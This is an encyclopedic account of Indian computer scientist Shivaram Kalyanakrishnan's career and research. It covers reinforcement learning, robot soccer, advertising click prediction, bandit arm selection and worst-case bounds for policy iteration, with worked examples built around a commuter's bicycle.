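# Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan: career, research and writing on AI in India

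## Education, posts and the ideas behind the research

Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan is an Indian computer scientist on the faculty of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay. He works mainly on reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. He took his doctorate under Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin, where simulated robot soccer was one of his test beds. His later work includes theory on how to choose among options by sampling them and how planning algorithms behave. He also served on the panel that produced the 2016 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that commissions periodic expert reports, and in 2018 he published a paper on AI in India.

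### Career

Kalyanakrishnan studied for his B.Tech. at IIT Madras from 2000 to 2004, with Deepak Khemani supervising his project. He began a Ph.D. at Austin in August 2004, interned at the Honda Research Institute in 2008, and finished the doctorate in December 2011. He then returned to India, where he was a research scientist at Yahoo Labs in Bangalore from February 2012 to June 2014. In July 2014 he moved to the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), also in Bangalore, as an INSPIRE Faculty Fellow. These dates come from an old curriculum vitae reproduced on AMiner, a database of researchers. His entry in VIDWAN, an Indian database of academics, also gives 2011 for the doctorate.

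INSPIRE, short for Innovation in Science Pursuit for Inspired Research, is a programme of the Indian government's Department of Science and Technology (DST). Its faculty fellowship pays early-career researchers to work at an Indian university or institute for a limited term. The term seems to be five years, since IISc lists a "DST INSPIRE Faculty Fellowship (2015-2020)" among one of its computer scientists' awards. VIDWAN dates Kalyanakrishnan's fellowship to 2013, so he presumably won it while still at Yahoo and took it up the next year.

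It is less clear when he joined IIT Bombay. The AI100 report gives it as his affiliation in September 2016, but VIDWAN lists him as an assistant professor there from April 2018. The earlier date is the better guide to his arrival because the VIDWAN entry is incomplete. It omits his time at Yahoo and IISc, and its figure for his total experience, 8 years and 5 months, covers only April 2018 to September 2026. Perhaps the terms of his appointment changed in April 2018. His present rank is also uncertain. VIDWAN lists him as "Assistant Professor", but the experience total may well update automatically, so it doesn't show that anyone has revised the job title since 2018.

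The same entry counts 45 publications, 40 of them in conference proceedings, which is where computer scientists put much of their best work.

### Reinforcement learning with a bicycle

Many of those papers assume a few concepts that a simple example can explain. Suppose a commuter owns a bicycle that is either in good order or worn. Riding it to work in good order earns her 10 points and has a 0.25 chance of leaving it worn. Riding it worn earns her 4 points, and it stays worn. On any day she can have it serviced instead, which loses her 2 points and gives her a bicycle in good order the next morning. A point tomorrow is worth 0.8 of a point today to her.

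This is a Markov decision problem (MDP), a model of repeated choice. It has states (good, worn), actions (ride, service), chances of moving between states, rewards, and a discount on later rewards. "Markov" means the chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the bicycle became worn.

A policy specifies which action to take in each state. One policy is to ride every day, whatever the state. A more careful one is to ride when the bicycle is good and service it when it is worn. To compare them, the commuter needs the value function, which gives the total future reward expected from each state under a policy.

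Take the lazy policy first. A worn bicycle brings 4 points a day for ever, which after discounting comes to 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20. The value V of a good bicycle satisfies

V = 10 + 0.8 × (0.75 × V + 0.25 × 20),

so V is 35. Under the careful policy each value depends on the other:

V(good) = 10 + 0.8 × (0.75 × V(good) + 0.25 × V(worn))

V(worn) = −2 + 0.8 × V(good)

The solution is 40 for a good bicycle and 30 for a worn one. The careful policy does better from both states, even though it forgoes 4 points and loses another 2 on service days.

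Another version of the value function gives the reward expected from taking a particular action now and following the policy from then on. Servicing a worn bicycle once and then returning to the lazy policy is worth −2 + 0.8 × 35 = 26, compared with 20 for riding on. So the commuter can discover that her policy is poor without evaluating any other.

All of this is planning, since she knew every number in advance. In reinforcement learning she does not know them, and has to act in order to find out. One way is to estimate the value function from the days she lives through. Another is policy search: try the lazy rule for a few months, then the careful one, and keep whichever earned more, with no value function at all. (Two of the 2009 papers in the VIDWAN list are about comparing and combining these approaches, a theme of his years in Austin.)

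Without the changing states, the problem becomes a multi-armed bandit, which involves choosing among options, or "arms", whose average rewards are unknown and can only be estimated from samples. The name comes from slot machines. Suppose the commuter has two routes to work, one that gets her there on time with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.6, but she knows neither figure. If she tries each route once, the better route comes out ahead with probability 0.32, the two tie with probability 0.56, and the worse route comes out ahead with probability 0.12. More trips would help her tell which route is better, but she can try only one each morning. The BibSLEIGH bibliography *Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan* lists two papers, from 2010 and 2012, on choosing good arms from samples.

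### Advertising data at Yahoo Labs

The other two papers in that bibliography, both from 2014, concern a different kind of unknown probability, the chance that a particular user will click on a particular ad. Estimating it helps a company that sells advertising space decide which ads to show and in what order. The company has records of past displays, each labelled with whether the user clicked. Learning from these records is supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, because the program fits labelled examples and takes no actions of its own.

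Prediction is difficult because almost nobody clicks on an ad, and fewer people buy. *Machine learning for advertising* (2013) puts the typical chance that someone buys a product within seven days of seeing an ad for it between 0.001 and 0.0000001. At the top of that range, 10,000 displays yield about ten purchases, and luck will often shift the count by three or more. At the bottom, it takes about ten million displays to get one purchase. A program that always predicts "no purchase" would be right at least 99.9% of the time but useless for ranking ads.

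Kalyanakrishnan was the first author of *On Building Decision Trees from Large-scale Data in Applications of On-line Advertising*, written with Deepthi Singh and Ravi Kant. ACM SIGWEB's *CIKM '14* (2014) lists it among the papers at that year's conference on information and knowledge management. A decision tree sorts examples by a sequence of questions, such as whether the user is on a phone and whether the page is about cricket. It estimates the chance of a click as the share of past examples on the same path that ended in one. Kalyanakrishnan, Singh and Kant argue that trees are an ideal choice for advertising because they combine features naturally. For example, a single path can represent users who are on a phone and reading about cricket in the evening.

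The problem arises with features that have many possible values, such as the website on which an ad appears. If 10,000 displays with a true click rate of 0.001 are spread evenly over 1,000 websites, each site has ten displays, and about 990 of the sites will have no clicks. A tree with one branch per site would estimate a click rate of zero for those 990. For a site with one click, it would estimate 0.1, which is a hundred times too high.

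The paper's first remedy is to cluster the values of a feature by the responses they produced. Websites with similar click rates share a branch, so the tree has fewer branches and more data in each. But a site can land in the high-click group through luck, and the second remedy, cross-validation, works against that kind of error. It holds back part of the data, judges each possible split by how well it predicts that part, and stops growing the tree when further splits do not help. The authors named the method CCDT and tried it on three probability-estimation tasks in online advertising. They report "significant improvements" in accuracy, though their abstract gives no figures.

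*GEV-Canonical Regression for Accurate Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2014) addresses rare outcomes through the penalty a learning program receives for its mistakes. Kalyanakrishnan is the third of four authors and is listed with a Yahoo address. The others, Arpit Agarwal, Harikrishna Narasimhan and Shivani Agarwal, were at IISc, where he moved that July.

They start from logistic regression, the standard method for this task. It computes a score v for each example by taking a weighted sum of the example's features, then turns the score into a probability with the curve 1 / (1 + e^(−v)). The curve is symmetric, and the method penalizes errors on the two classes equally. When positive examples are few, it tends to underestimate their probability. Practitioners often discard some of the negative examples, or give the positive ones more weight, and then correct the resulting estimates.

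In 2010 the statisticians Xia Wang and Dipak Dey had suggested a lopsided curve instead, from the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution that statisticians use for rare events:

probability = exp(−(1 + ξv)^(−1/ξ))

The number ξ sets how lopsided the curve is. In the limit where ξ is 0, a score of 2 gives a probability of 0.87 and a score of −2 gives 0.0006, while the logistic curve gives 0.88 and 0.12. Much more of the lopsided curve therefore covers very small probabilities. But Wang and Dey in effect paired it with the logarithmic penalty of logistic regression. If the program gave a click probability q, this penalty is −ln(q) when the click happened and −ln(1 − q) when it did not. When ξ is below −1, or is 0.1 or more, the pairing makes the total penalty non-convex. The penalty can then have several local minima, and an algorithm that reduces it step by step may stop at one that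 is not the lowest.

Agarwal and colleagues kept the curve and replaced the penalty. A penalty is "proper" if reporting the true probability minimises its expected size, and earlier theory shows that every such curve has exactly one strictly proper penalty as its natural partner, the "canonical" one. Write ω(q) for the rate at which the score must rise as the probability q rises. The canonical penalty for predicting q̂ is then

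- the integral of (1 − q) ω(q) from q̂ to 1, if the example is positive;
- the integral of q ω(q) from 0 to q̂, if it is negative.

Suppose the true probability is η. The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to the prediction q̂ is ω(q̂) × (q̂ − η), which is zero exactly when q̂ = η, so the penalty is proper. The derivative with respect to the score is q̂ − 1 for a positive example and q̂ for a negative one. Both increase with the score, so the penalty is convex in the score and any local minimum is also a global one, whatever the value of ξ. For most values of ξ, the GEV curve covers only part of the number line, so the algorithm also has to clip scores that fall outside that range. Otherwise, the fitting procedure is much like the usual one for logistic regression, with ξ chosen on separate validation data.

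The authors first tested the method on artificial data with 100 features, where they knew the true probabilities. Positive examples made up 1.6%, 3.1% and 9.5% of the three data sets. The new method's estimates were closer to the true probabilities than those of most of the six other methods, especially with small training sets. The authors then tested it on 12 public data sets from a repository at the University of California, Irvine, on subjects such as cars, glass and diabetes. For these they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The results on the four data sets with the rarest positive class were as follows.

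| Data set | Examples | Share positive | Logistic regression | GEV-canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery | 12,960 | 2.5% | 0.0084 | 0.0084 |
| Letter-A | 20,000 | 3.9% | 0.0079 | 0.0080 |
| Car | 1,728 | 4.0% | 0.0266 | 0.0259 |
| Glass | 214 | 7.9% | 0.0670 | 0.0649 |

These differences are small, and there is no gain on the two rarest classes. Both of those data sets are large, which fits the authors' view that the method helps most when examples are scarce. The case for the new method is mostly that it seldom does badly. Over all 12 data sets, it had or tied for the best Brier score on six and was significantly worse than the best method on only one. Ordinary logistic regression was significantly worse than the best on six, and discarding negative examples and correcting afterwards, a common fix, was significantly worse on 11.

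None of the 12 data sets comes from advertising, and even their rarest class is 25 times as common as purchases are at the highest rate given in *Machine learning for advertising*. Speed would also have been a problem. The new method trained faster than Wang and Dey's pairing on every data set, in one case taking about 6,500 seconds instead of 72,600. But training on the 20,000 examples in Letter-A still took almost 11 hours, including the search for good settings. Agarwal and colleagues left large-scale versions to future work.

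## Doctoral research in Austin: robot soccer and choosing by sampling

### Half field offense

Kalyanakrishnan's early work at Austin used the simulator of RoboCup, an annual robot soccer competition. Stone and others had already proposed a test problem called keepaway, in which one team tries to keep the ball from another inside a small rectangle. In *Half Field Offense in RoboCup Soccer*, Kalyanakrishnan, Liu and Stone (2007) turned keepaway into a task closer to soccer. Four attackers start near the halfway line against five defenders, including a goalkeeper. The episode ends when the attackers score, lose the ball or put it out of play.

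The defenders follow a fixed strategy, and so do the attackers without the ball, who hold an arc formation. Only the attacker with the ball learns. That player can shoot, dribble towards the goal, or pass to the nearest, second-nearest or third-nearest teammate. The state consists of 17 distances and angles, such as each attacker's distance from the goal and from the nearest defender, and the widest open angle for a shot. The reward is 1 for a goal, -0.2 for losing the ball to a defender, -0.1 for sending it out of play or into the goalkeeper's hands, and 0 otherwise.

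The players learn with Sarsa, a method that keeps an estimate of each action's value in each state and corrects it after every step:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.125 × (reward + estimate for the next action − old estimate)

Suppose player A passes to B, a choice with an estimated value of 0.20, and B then dribbles, which has an estimated value of 0.36. The pass brought no immediate reward, so its new value is 0.20 + 0.125 × (0 + 0.36 − 0.20) = 0.22.

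In the method that had worked for keepaway, each player learned alone and corrected its estimates only when it got the ball back or the episode ended. If A never touched the ball again and the goalkeeper caught B's shot, A's estimate for the pass would fall to about 0.16, even though the pass was good. A player who never had the ball would learn nothing from the episode. This is a serious waste early in training, when goals are rare. Players who choose their actions at random score in less than 1% of episodes.

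Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues therefore had the player with the ball broadcast the state, the action and the reward after every action. All the teammates then made the same correction to their estimates. The estimates stayed nearly identical, so the team in effect became a single learner who always had the ball.

Attackers who shared experience ended up scoring in 32% of episodes, compared with 23% for those who learned alone. Against defenders from UvA Trilearn, which won the RoboCup simulation league in 2003, the rates were 11% and 5%. UvA Trilearn's own attackers did only slightly better than 11%, a difference that could be due to chance. Players learned more slowly when only some of them shared experience. The broadcasts gave players both earlier corrections and more of them, and the experiments don't show how much each contributed to the gain. The task was also easier than a real RoboCup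 match, because players could see in all directions and a separate program relayed their messages.

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues won the best student paper award at the 2006 RoboCup symposium for this work. Hausknecht, Mupparaju and colleagues (2016) later turned the task into a ready-made research environment in *Half Field Offense*, because the full RoboCup task can take weeks to set up. Kalyanakrishnan, by then at IIT Bombay, was a co-author.

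He also worked on falling robots with Ambarish Goswami of the Honda Research Institute, where he had been an intern. They trained a program on simulated pushes to predict whether a humanoid was about to fall, so that the robot could switch from keeping its balance to limiting the damage. The program had to predict falls early enough to be useful without raising too many false alarms.

### Which learning method for which problem?

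Soccer has two complications that the bicycle problem lacks. The players' sensors are noisy, so they can't determine the exact state. Positions also vary continuously, so no table can hold a separate value for every state. The program needs a formula that gives similar values to similar states, and the formula may be unable to represent the true value function.

In *On Learning with Imperfect Representations*, Kalyanakrishnan and Stone (2011) argued that such complications are normal and that tables seldom work in practice. A survey they published the same year covers 25 applications, from elevators to epilepsy treatment. In 16 of them the learner could not fully observe the state, and 22 used approximation. Most theoretical guarantees that a learning method will find the best policy do not cover such cases.

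This was the starting point of the thesis. The slides of an August 2011 talk, *Characterizing Reinforcement Learning Methods through Parameterized Learning Problems*, give the thesis question in two parts: how well do different methods perform under these conditions, and can one method both learn from little experience and end up with a good policy?

One would expect a trade-off between value-function methods and policy search. A value-function method such as Sarsa learns from every step, but it depends on its estimates being roughly right. Policy search only has to give the right action the highest score, though it learns only from the total reward of whole episodes. Under the careful bicycle policy, servicing a worn bicycle is worth 30 and riding it for one more day is worth 28. A program that scored these actions 1 and 0 would still act correctly, even though its values would be badly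 wrong.

To test this in a journal article with the same title as the talk, Kalyanakrishnan and Stone (2011) built an artificial problem small enough to run thousands of times. The learner starts at a random cell of a square grid and moves north or east until it reaches the far edge, collecting a reward between 0 and 1 at each cell. Square tiles are laid over the grid, each with one weight for north and one for east. To choose a move, the learner adds up the weights for each direction from the tiles that cover its cell and takes the direction with the higher total.

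The experimenters could adjust five features separately:

- the size of the grid, usually 10 by 10, with 81 cells where the learner has to choose
- the chance that a move goes in the other direction
- the state noise, meaning how far the cell that the learner observes can be from its true one
- the number of tiles as a share of the number of cells, which they called expressiveness and wrote χ
- the width of the tiles, which determines how far a lesson from one cell spreads to its neighbours

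When χ is 1 and each tile covers one cell, this is an ordinary table. When χ is 0.4, there are only 32 tiles for 81 cells.

The authors chose Sarsa to represent the value-function methods after it did at least as well as two closely related methods. For policy search they chose CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), which draws a batch of random weight settings, tests each as a policy over many episodes, and draws the next batch from the region around the best ones. Both methods adjusted the same weights, and the authors knew of no earlier comparison that had held the representation fixed in this way. They tuned each method automatically for each problem, ran it at least 1,000 times, and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best possible policy scored 1.

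With a perfect table, Sarsa came close to the best possible policy, typically within a few thousand episodes. CMA-ES had not caught up after 50,000 episodes, whatever the grid size or the randomness of the moves. Removing tiles changed the ranking. With tiles five cells wide and no state noise, Sarsa did better when χ was 0.7 or more, and CMA-ES did better when it was 0.5 or less. When χ was 0.4, Sarsa levelled off at a score of about 0.7, compared with almost 0.9 with the full set of tiles. State noise hurt both methods, and which one then did better depended on tile width.

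The crossing point depends on the length of training. Sarsa gained little after 50,000 episodes, but CMA-ES was still improving at a million. In tests on three problems at different training lengths, Sarsa was ahead on all three up to 25,000 episodes. So someone with a poor representation and little data might still do better with Sarsa.

Some other findings were less expected. A common trick is to start with estimates that are too high, so that the learner tries everything before settling on a choice. This worked with a table but hurt performance as soon as tiles covered several cells. Sarsa's score fell as the tiles widened from one cell to five, rose as they widened to nine, and then fell without recovering. The authors could not explain this pattern, though they suspected that cells at the edge of the grid played a part.

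Kalyanakrishnan and Stone presented this work as a starting point for further experiments. Their learner had only two actions, and starting in random cells removed most of its need to explore. The study was also done before deep learning transformed the field. It used at most a few hundred weights and left out policy-gradient methods, which are now the main way to train large models with reinforcement learning.

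### Combining the two

For the second part of his thesis question, Kalyanakrishnan looked for a method with both strengths. The simplest candidate runs Sarsa for 2,500 episodes, then uses the resulting weights as the starting point for CMA-ES. In the 2011 experiments, this combination did at least as well as CMA-ES alone at every setting reported, and better when the noise was low and χ was high. However, it only slightly widened the range of problems on which policy search beat Sarsa.

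A 2009 outline of the thesis, *Integrating Value Function-Based and Policy Search Methods for Sequential Decision Making*, is more positive. It reports that a similar combination outperformed both of its component methods on most of the grid problems tested and also worked on keepaway. At that stage, the combination used the cross-entropy method, a simpler relative of CMA-ES, for policy search.

The outline also describes combining the methods by dividing the task between them. In keepaway, the player with the ball has to decide when and where to pass, which earlier researchers had taught players to do with a value-function method. The players without the ball have to get into open space. That method is poorly suited to this problem because several players move at once, so Kalyanakrishnan and Stone used policy search. Combined with a hand-written passing rule, the learned movement was as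 good as the best hand-written movement. The players could also learn both skills together. This work won the RoboCup symposium's best student paper award in 2009, Kalyanakrishnan's second.

He completed the thesis, *Learning Methods for Sequential Decision Making with Imperfect Representations*, in December 2011. He concluded that no single method is best and that the representation should guide the choice, or, in the words of the August slides, "Different horses (learning methods) for different courses (representations)". Combining methods worked on the grids and in keepaway, but someone still had to decide when to switch methods or how to divide the task.

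### From policy search to bandits

Policy search is slow partly because luck affects every test of a policy. In one of the grid experiments, the cross-entropy method worked best when it tested 63 policies for 44 episodes each, kept the top 15% (about nine), and repeated this 18 times, which used almost all of the 50,000 episodes. Many of those episodes were probably wasted, because a very poor policy got as many as one on the borderline between ninth and tenth place.

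Choosing the best nine of 63 policies from noisy tests is a bandit problem in which each policy is an arm. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone defined the general version in 2010, in *Efficient Selection of Multiple Bandit Arms*, as finding the m arms with the highest averages out of n, using as few samples as possible. They named it Explore-m and noted that it also comes up in simulation and industrial engineering. One of their algorithms, Halving, had a sound guarantee but needed about the same number of samples whether the arms were easy or hard to tell apart. Another, Adapt, was meant to use fewer samples in easy cases, but Gergely Neu pointed out to them that the guarantee they claimed for it was wrong.

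In *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits* (2012), Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari, Peter Auer of the University of Leoben in Austria, and Stone acknowledged the mistake and supplied a replacement, LUCB. Kalyanakrishnan was at Yahoo by the time the paper appeared, but he did much of his work on it as a student.

"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". Each sample gives a reward of 0 or 1. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a risk δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm the algorithm returns must have a true average reward no more than ε below that of the m-th best arm.

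LUCB starts by sampling every arm once. After that, each round t goes as follows.

1. For each arm, compute the average reward so far and a margin of error. For an arm with u samples the margin is √(ln(5nt⁴/4δ) / 2u), which shrinks as u grows. The average minus the margin is the lower confidence bound, and the average plus the margin is the upper one.
2. Put the m arms with the highest averages in a provisional top group and the rest in a bottom group.
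3. Find the top-group arm with the lowest lower bound and the bottom-group arm with the highest upper bound. These are the two arms most likely to be in the wrong group.
4. If that upper bound exceeds that lower bound by less than ε, stop and return the top group. Otherwise sample both arms once and start the next round.

Suppose the task is to find the best two of four policies, with ε and δ both 0.1. By round 1,003 the algorithm has taken 2,000 samples, with these results:

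| Policy | Samples | Average | Margin | Relevant bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (top group) | 300 | 0.80 | 0.229 | lower: 0.571 |
| B (top group) | 700 | 0.62 | 0.150 | lower: 0.470 |
| C (bottom group) | 600 | 0.52 | 0.162 | upper: 0.682 |
| D (bottom group) | 400 | 0.50 | 0.199 | upper: 0.699 |

B has the lowest lower bound in the top group. D has the highest upper bound in the bottom group, even though C has a better average, because D has been sampled fewer times. These two bounds differ by 0.699 − 0.470 = 0.229, which is more than 0.1, so the algorithm samples B and D once more. It doesn't sample A, because A is unlikely to drop out of the top two.

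The guarantee comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average strays far from its true value. If LUCB returns a bad arm, it must have left out a good one. The stopping rule allows this only if the bad arm's average was too high, or the good arm's too low, by more than its margin. With the margin above, the chance of such an error for a given arm, sample count and round is at most δ/(1.25nt⁴). Adding this up over n arms and up to t sample counts gives at most δ/(1.25t³) for a round. The sum of 1/t³ over all rounds is about 1.2, so the total risk stays below δ.

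The more original result concerns the expected number of samples. Let the gap of a top-m arm be its distance from the best arm outside the top m, and the gap of any other arm be its distance from the m-th best. The difficulty of the problem is then

H = the sum over all arms of 1 / (the larger of the gap and ε/2)²

and the expected number of samples is at most of the order of H × log(H/δ). If the averages in the table were the true ones, the gaps would be 0.28, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12, and H would be about 282. If all four policies were nearly equal, H would be 1,600. The constants in the proof are very loose, though. They allow about 650,000 samples for the easier case, when a few thousand would probably do.

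Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues believed this kind of bound was new even for finding a single best arm. Earlier algorithms discarded arms as they ran, and a run that discarded the wrong one could go on for a very long time. LUCB discards nothing until it stops, so its bound on the average number of samples includes runs that end in a mistake. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on Halving by more than a constant factor.

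Kalyanakrishnan made the next advance with Emilie Kaufmann, a French bandit researcher. LUCB's margin depends on the number of samples but not on their average, although an average near 0 or 1 is much less variable than one near 0.5. In *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*, Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013) replaced this margin with an interval based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. If an arm has succeeded in 20 of 1,000 trials, and the confidence level is one where the old margin would be 0.05, the old interval runs from −0.03 to 0.07 and the new one from about 0.009 to 0.037. Their algorithm, KL-LUCB, has a better bound. They also found evidence that sampling the most doubtful arms works better than "racing", which samples all the surviving arms equally and eliminates them one by one.

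Later researchers have come closer to the fewest samples possible. The 2012 paper included a conjecture that any algorithm needs on the order of H × log(1/δ) samples. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014), by Kaufmann, Olivier Cappé and Aurélien Garivier, proved a lower bound of this kind for the case with no tolerance. In 2016 Garivier and Kaufmann published Track-and-Stop, an algorithm for finding the single best arm whose expected number of samples matches the theoretical minimum as δ approaches zero. In *PAC Identification of Many Good Arms in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), Kalyanakrishnan moved on to an easier goal for problems with very many arms, finding any k of the best m.

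## Research and teaching at IIT Bombay

Kalyanakrishnan continued to work on bandits at IIT Bombay, but his longest-running research there is on policy iteration, a planning method that Ronald Howard introduced in 1960. Policy iteration evaluates a policy, switches to better actions where they exist, and repeats until there are none. It finishes quickly on ordinary problems, but Kalyanakrishnan and his students have tried to work out how many rounds it can take on the worst ones.

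### Policy iteration with a bicycle

The commuter's bicycle problem has two states and two actions, so there are four policies. Suppose she starts with the worst policy, having the bicycle serviced every day. She loses 2 points a day forever, so each state is worth −2 / (1 − 0.8) = −10.

She then calculates the value of riding once and returning to the old policy afterwards. With a good bicycle, the value is 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = 2, and with a worn one it is 4 + 0.8 × (−10) = −4. Both are better than −10, so both states are "improvable". By a standard theorem, if she permanently switches the action in one or more improvable states, the new policy is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. If no state is improvable, the policy is optimal.

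The theorem doesn't tell her which improvable states to switch. Howard's version switches all of them at once:

| Round | If good | If worn | Value of good | Value of worn | Improvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | service | service | −10 | −10 | both |
| 2 | ride | ride | 35 | 20 | worn |
| 3 | ride | service | 40 | 30 | neither |

The switch to riding a worn bicycle was a mistake she had to undo. If she had switched only the good state in round 1, she would have had the best policy by round 2, while switching only the worn state would have taken her through all four policies.

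Kalyanakrishnan, Mall and Goyal showed in *Batch-Switching Policy Iteration* (2016) that Howard's version never needs more than three rounds on a problem of this size. If only one state is improvable at the start, the policy that changes only the other state is no better than the first, so it never comes up. If both are improvable, the second policy differs from the first in both states. The third is better than both and differs from each in one state, so switching either state would only bring back a worse policy.

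### Why the worst case is hard to bound

With n states and k actions there are kⁿ policies, or about 268 million for 28 states and two actions. Each round takes little computation, since evaluating a policy only means solving n linear equations. No policy comes up twice, but this guarantees only that the method stops within kⁿ rounds. Proving a better bound requires showing that each round rules out many policies the method has not visited, whatever the rewards and the chances of moving between states.

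The number of rounds is easier to bound if the bound can depend on the discount factor. Each round of Howard's version multiplies the largest shortfall from the best possible values by at most that factor. *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this fact to build a faster randomised method. With the commuter's discount factor of 0.8, ten rounds cut the shortfall to 11% or less of its original size, but with a factor of 0.9999 they guarantee a reduction of only about 0.1%. Kalyanakrishnan's group has mostly looked for "strong" bounds, which depend only on the numbers of states and actions.

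Mansour and Singh (1999), in *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, proved the first strong bounds better than kⁿ. For two actions, they showed that Howard's version needs at most on the order of 2ⁿ/n rounds, and that a variant that switches a random subset of the improvable states needs at most about 1.7172ⁿ on average. They did not think either bound was tight, and the only lower bound they knew for policy iteration in general was n.

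### Batches and random choices

In the 2016 paper, Kalyanakrishnan, Utkarsh Mall and Ritish Goyal listed every sequence of policies that Howard's version could follow on a small problem without contradicting the improvement theorem. The longest sequence had 3 policies for two states, 5 for three, 8 for four, 13 for five and 21 for six. For seven states they took a limit of 33 from other researchers' computations, and they could not get one for eight. They devised this approach independently, but credited earlier work that turned out to be equivalent.

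To use these limits on larger problems, they divided the states into numbered batches. In each round their algorithm switches all the improvable states in the highest-numbered batch that has any, and leaves the other batches unchanged. With 14 states in two batches of seven, the second batch can go through at most 33 settings before it has nothing left to improve. The first batch changes only after that, and it also has at most 33 settings, so the total is at most 33 × 33 = 1,089 rounds, compared with 16,384 possible policies. For n states the bound is 33^(n/7), or just under 1.6479ⁿ.

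Howard's version is the special case in which all the states form one batch. The bound falls as the batch size rises from one to seven. If that trend continued, Howard's version would also need at most 1.6479ⁿ rounds, but the authors could not prove it. In their experiments on random problems with 1,000 states, Howard's version was about a hundred times more efficient than batches of seven, even though its proven bound was weaker.

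That year Kalyanakrishnan also worked on random choices with Neeldhara Misra of IIT Gandhinagar and Aditya Gopalan of IISc. Their paper, *Randomised Procedures for Initialising and Switching Actions in Policy Iteration* (2016), first looks for a good starting policy. The method defines a ranking of all the policies, evaluates a random sample and starts from the highest-ranked one in it. With 28 states and two actions, the best of 16,384 random policies has, on average, about 16,384 others above it. Policy iteration only moves up such a ranking, so the whole process takes on average at most about 33,000 evaluations. In general, for n states and k actions, the bound is on the order of k^(n/2). This is far below the batch-switching bound, but half the evaluations come before the first improvement and would be wasted on an ordinary problem.

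Their other idea applies when a state has several better actions. Switching one state at a time and choosing among its better actions at random gives a bound of (2 + ln(k − 1))ⁿ. A random choice tends to skip many of the remaining actions. If nine actions are better than the current one, reaching the best takes about 2.8 switches on average, though it could take nine. For ten actions the bound is about 4.2ⁿ, compared with about 8.0ⁿ for Mansour and Singh's randomised method.

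These are averages, and an unlucky run could take longer. In *Improved Strong Worst-Case Upper Bounds for MDP Planning*, Anchit Gupta and Kalyanakrishnan (2017) extended algorithms for two actions to any number. Applied to batch switching, their method gives a bound of k^(0.7207n), apart from a polynomial factor. Doubling the number of actions multiplies the bound by 1.6479ⁿ. For ten actions the bound is about 5.3ⁿ, which is worse than the randomised bound but holds for every run. They also extended the Fibonacci Seesaw, a different kind of algorithm, and got a bound of k^(0.6834n).

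In 2019, Meet Taraviya and Kalyanakrishnan used geometry in *A Tighter Analysis of Randomised Policy Iteration*. The four bicycle policies can be placed at the corners of a square, with an arrow along each side pointing to the better policy. With three states, the shape is a cube, and with four it is a four-dimensional cube with 16 corners. The arrows never form a loop, and every face has exactly one corner that no arrow leaves. Taraviya and Kalyanakrishnan used a computer to list all 12,640 such patterns in four dimensions, counting patterns that differ only in labelling as one.

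Only 6,113 of these satisfy a further condition, due to Fred Holt and Victor Klee, that every MDP must meet. On those, Howard's version never needs more than seven rounds. The old limit of eight came from a single pattern that no MDP can produce. Switching a random subset of the improvable states takes at most 6.5544 rounds on average. Using either method inside batches of four improves the 2016 bound:

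| Method, for two actions | Most rounds | With 28 states |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating every policy | 2ⁿ | 268,435,456 |
| Batches of seven (2016) | 33^(n/7) | 1,185,921 |
| Batches of four (2019) | 7^(n/4) | 823,543 |
| Batches of four, random subsets (2019) | 6.5544^(n/4) on average | about 520,000 |

The same paper gave the first exponential improvement on kⁿ for a form of Howard's version that chooses at random among the better actions in each state, when there are at least five actions. But a method with a weaker guarantee again did best in the experiments. On random problems with 60 states, the form that picks the highest-valued action in each state needed by far the fewest rounds. Taraviya and Kalyanakrishnan attributed this mismatch to both the looseness of the bounds and their choice of test problems.

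In *Lower Bounds for Policy Iteration on Multi-action MDPs* (2020), Kalyanakrishnan and five students looked for problems with three or more actions on which policy iteration takes many rounds.

### Problems without chance

In a deterministic MDP, taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Such MDPs are a natural place to look for better bounds because each policy can be drawn as a set of arrows from state to state.

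Thomas Hansen conjectured in his 2012 thesis that, with two actions, Howard's version of policy iteration needs at most on the order of φⁿ rounds, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. The figures from the small cases, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21, fit this well because they are Fibonacci numbers, and the ratio between neighbours approaches φ. *Upper Bounds for All and Max-gain Policy Iteration Algorithms on Deterministic MDPs* (Goenka, Gupta, Khyalia and colleagues, 2022), which Kalyanakrishnan co-wrote, proved the conjecture for deterministic problems, apart from a polynomial factor. It also bounded the number of rounds for every other variant of policy iteration on these problems. One variant was already known to take more rounds than its bound on some problems with chance, so chance makes two-action problems harder for policy iteration.

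In *Howard's Policy Iteration is Subexponential for Deterministic Markov Decision Problems*, Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan (2025) improved on the exponential bound of φⁿ for rewards that can each be written in a fixed number of binary digits. With two actions and whole-number rewards whose length grows no faster than log n, the number of rounds is at most exponential in √n × (log n)^(3/2). Ignoring the logarithm, four times as many states only doubles the exponent. The bound holds for any discount, and for rewards of any size if there are only two different ones.

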